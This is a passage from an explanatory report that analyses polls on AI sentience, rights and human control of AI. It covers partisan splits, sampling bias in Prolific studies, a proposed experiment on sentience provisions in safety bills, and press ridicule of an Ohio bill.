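| 2023 | The development of sentient AI should be banned | 69% |
| 2026 | AI should always be a tool under human control | 77% |
| 2026 | Advanced AI should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood | 11% |

In 2023 people imagined an AI that was sentient, while the 2026 poll asked about advanced AI and offered "tool" as the alternative. A person could consistently favor rights for a sentient machine and doubt that any machine will ever be sentient, so the drop from 38 to 11 percent doesn't show that support for AI rights collapsed.

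Respect for sentient AI had the support of 71 percent of respondents, and a ban on creating it had the support of 69 percent. If the same people answered both questions, at least 40 percent agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because someone who thinks a machine could suffer has a good reason not to build it. Advocates of AI welfare and advocates of AI safety could therefore support the same ban.

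Neither party's voters were close to a majority for AI personhood in the 2026 poll, although the headline figures don't separate Republicans from Democrats. About 284 respondents chose eventual eligibility, from a sample that included 1,013 Democrats and 915 Republicans. Even if all 284 had belonged to one party, they would have made up only 28 percent of the Democrats or 31 percent of the Republicans, ignoring any weighting of the answers. Trust may matter more than party. According to *The Sentience Readiness Index*, people in the Sentience Institute's surveys who trusted the government tended to favor AI regulation, while those who trusted AI companies tended to oppose it.

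These results can depend on how researchers recruit participants. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared a nationally representative sample from 2024 with one from Prolific, a website that supplies paid study participants. Attitudes in the two samples differed substantially, even though the Prolific sample closely matched the population in age and sex. Researchers run many AI experiments through such websites, so the results on sentience may not apply to the whole country.

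### Does mentioning sentience cost other measures support?

No experiment seems to have tested whether mentioning AI sentience lowers support for other AI measures. One of the closest studies, *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), examines how people's reactions to an AI depend on whether they think of it as autonomous or as sentient. But people's reactions to an AI are a poor guide to how they would judge a bill on safety testing or hiring software.

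Researchers could easily test directly how sentience provisions affect support for a safety bill by randomly assigning people to read one of three versions: one that doesn't mention sentience, one with a section on protecting AI systems from mistreatment, and one with a personhood ban. The polls suggest that the ban would lose the bill little support and might gain it some. The section on mistreatment would probably lose votes, because few people favor AI rights and some might take it as a sign that the sponsors aren't serious.

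Even a ban can attract ridicule. After Claggett introduced his bill in Ohio, Stephen Colbert used *The Late Show* to mock its clause on marrying AI, and Ohio Capital Journal opened its story with the marriage ban before explaining that there was "a lot more to the bill". The provisions on sentience and marriage got the bill noticed, but industry focused mostly on the liability rules, which would have affected far more people.
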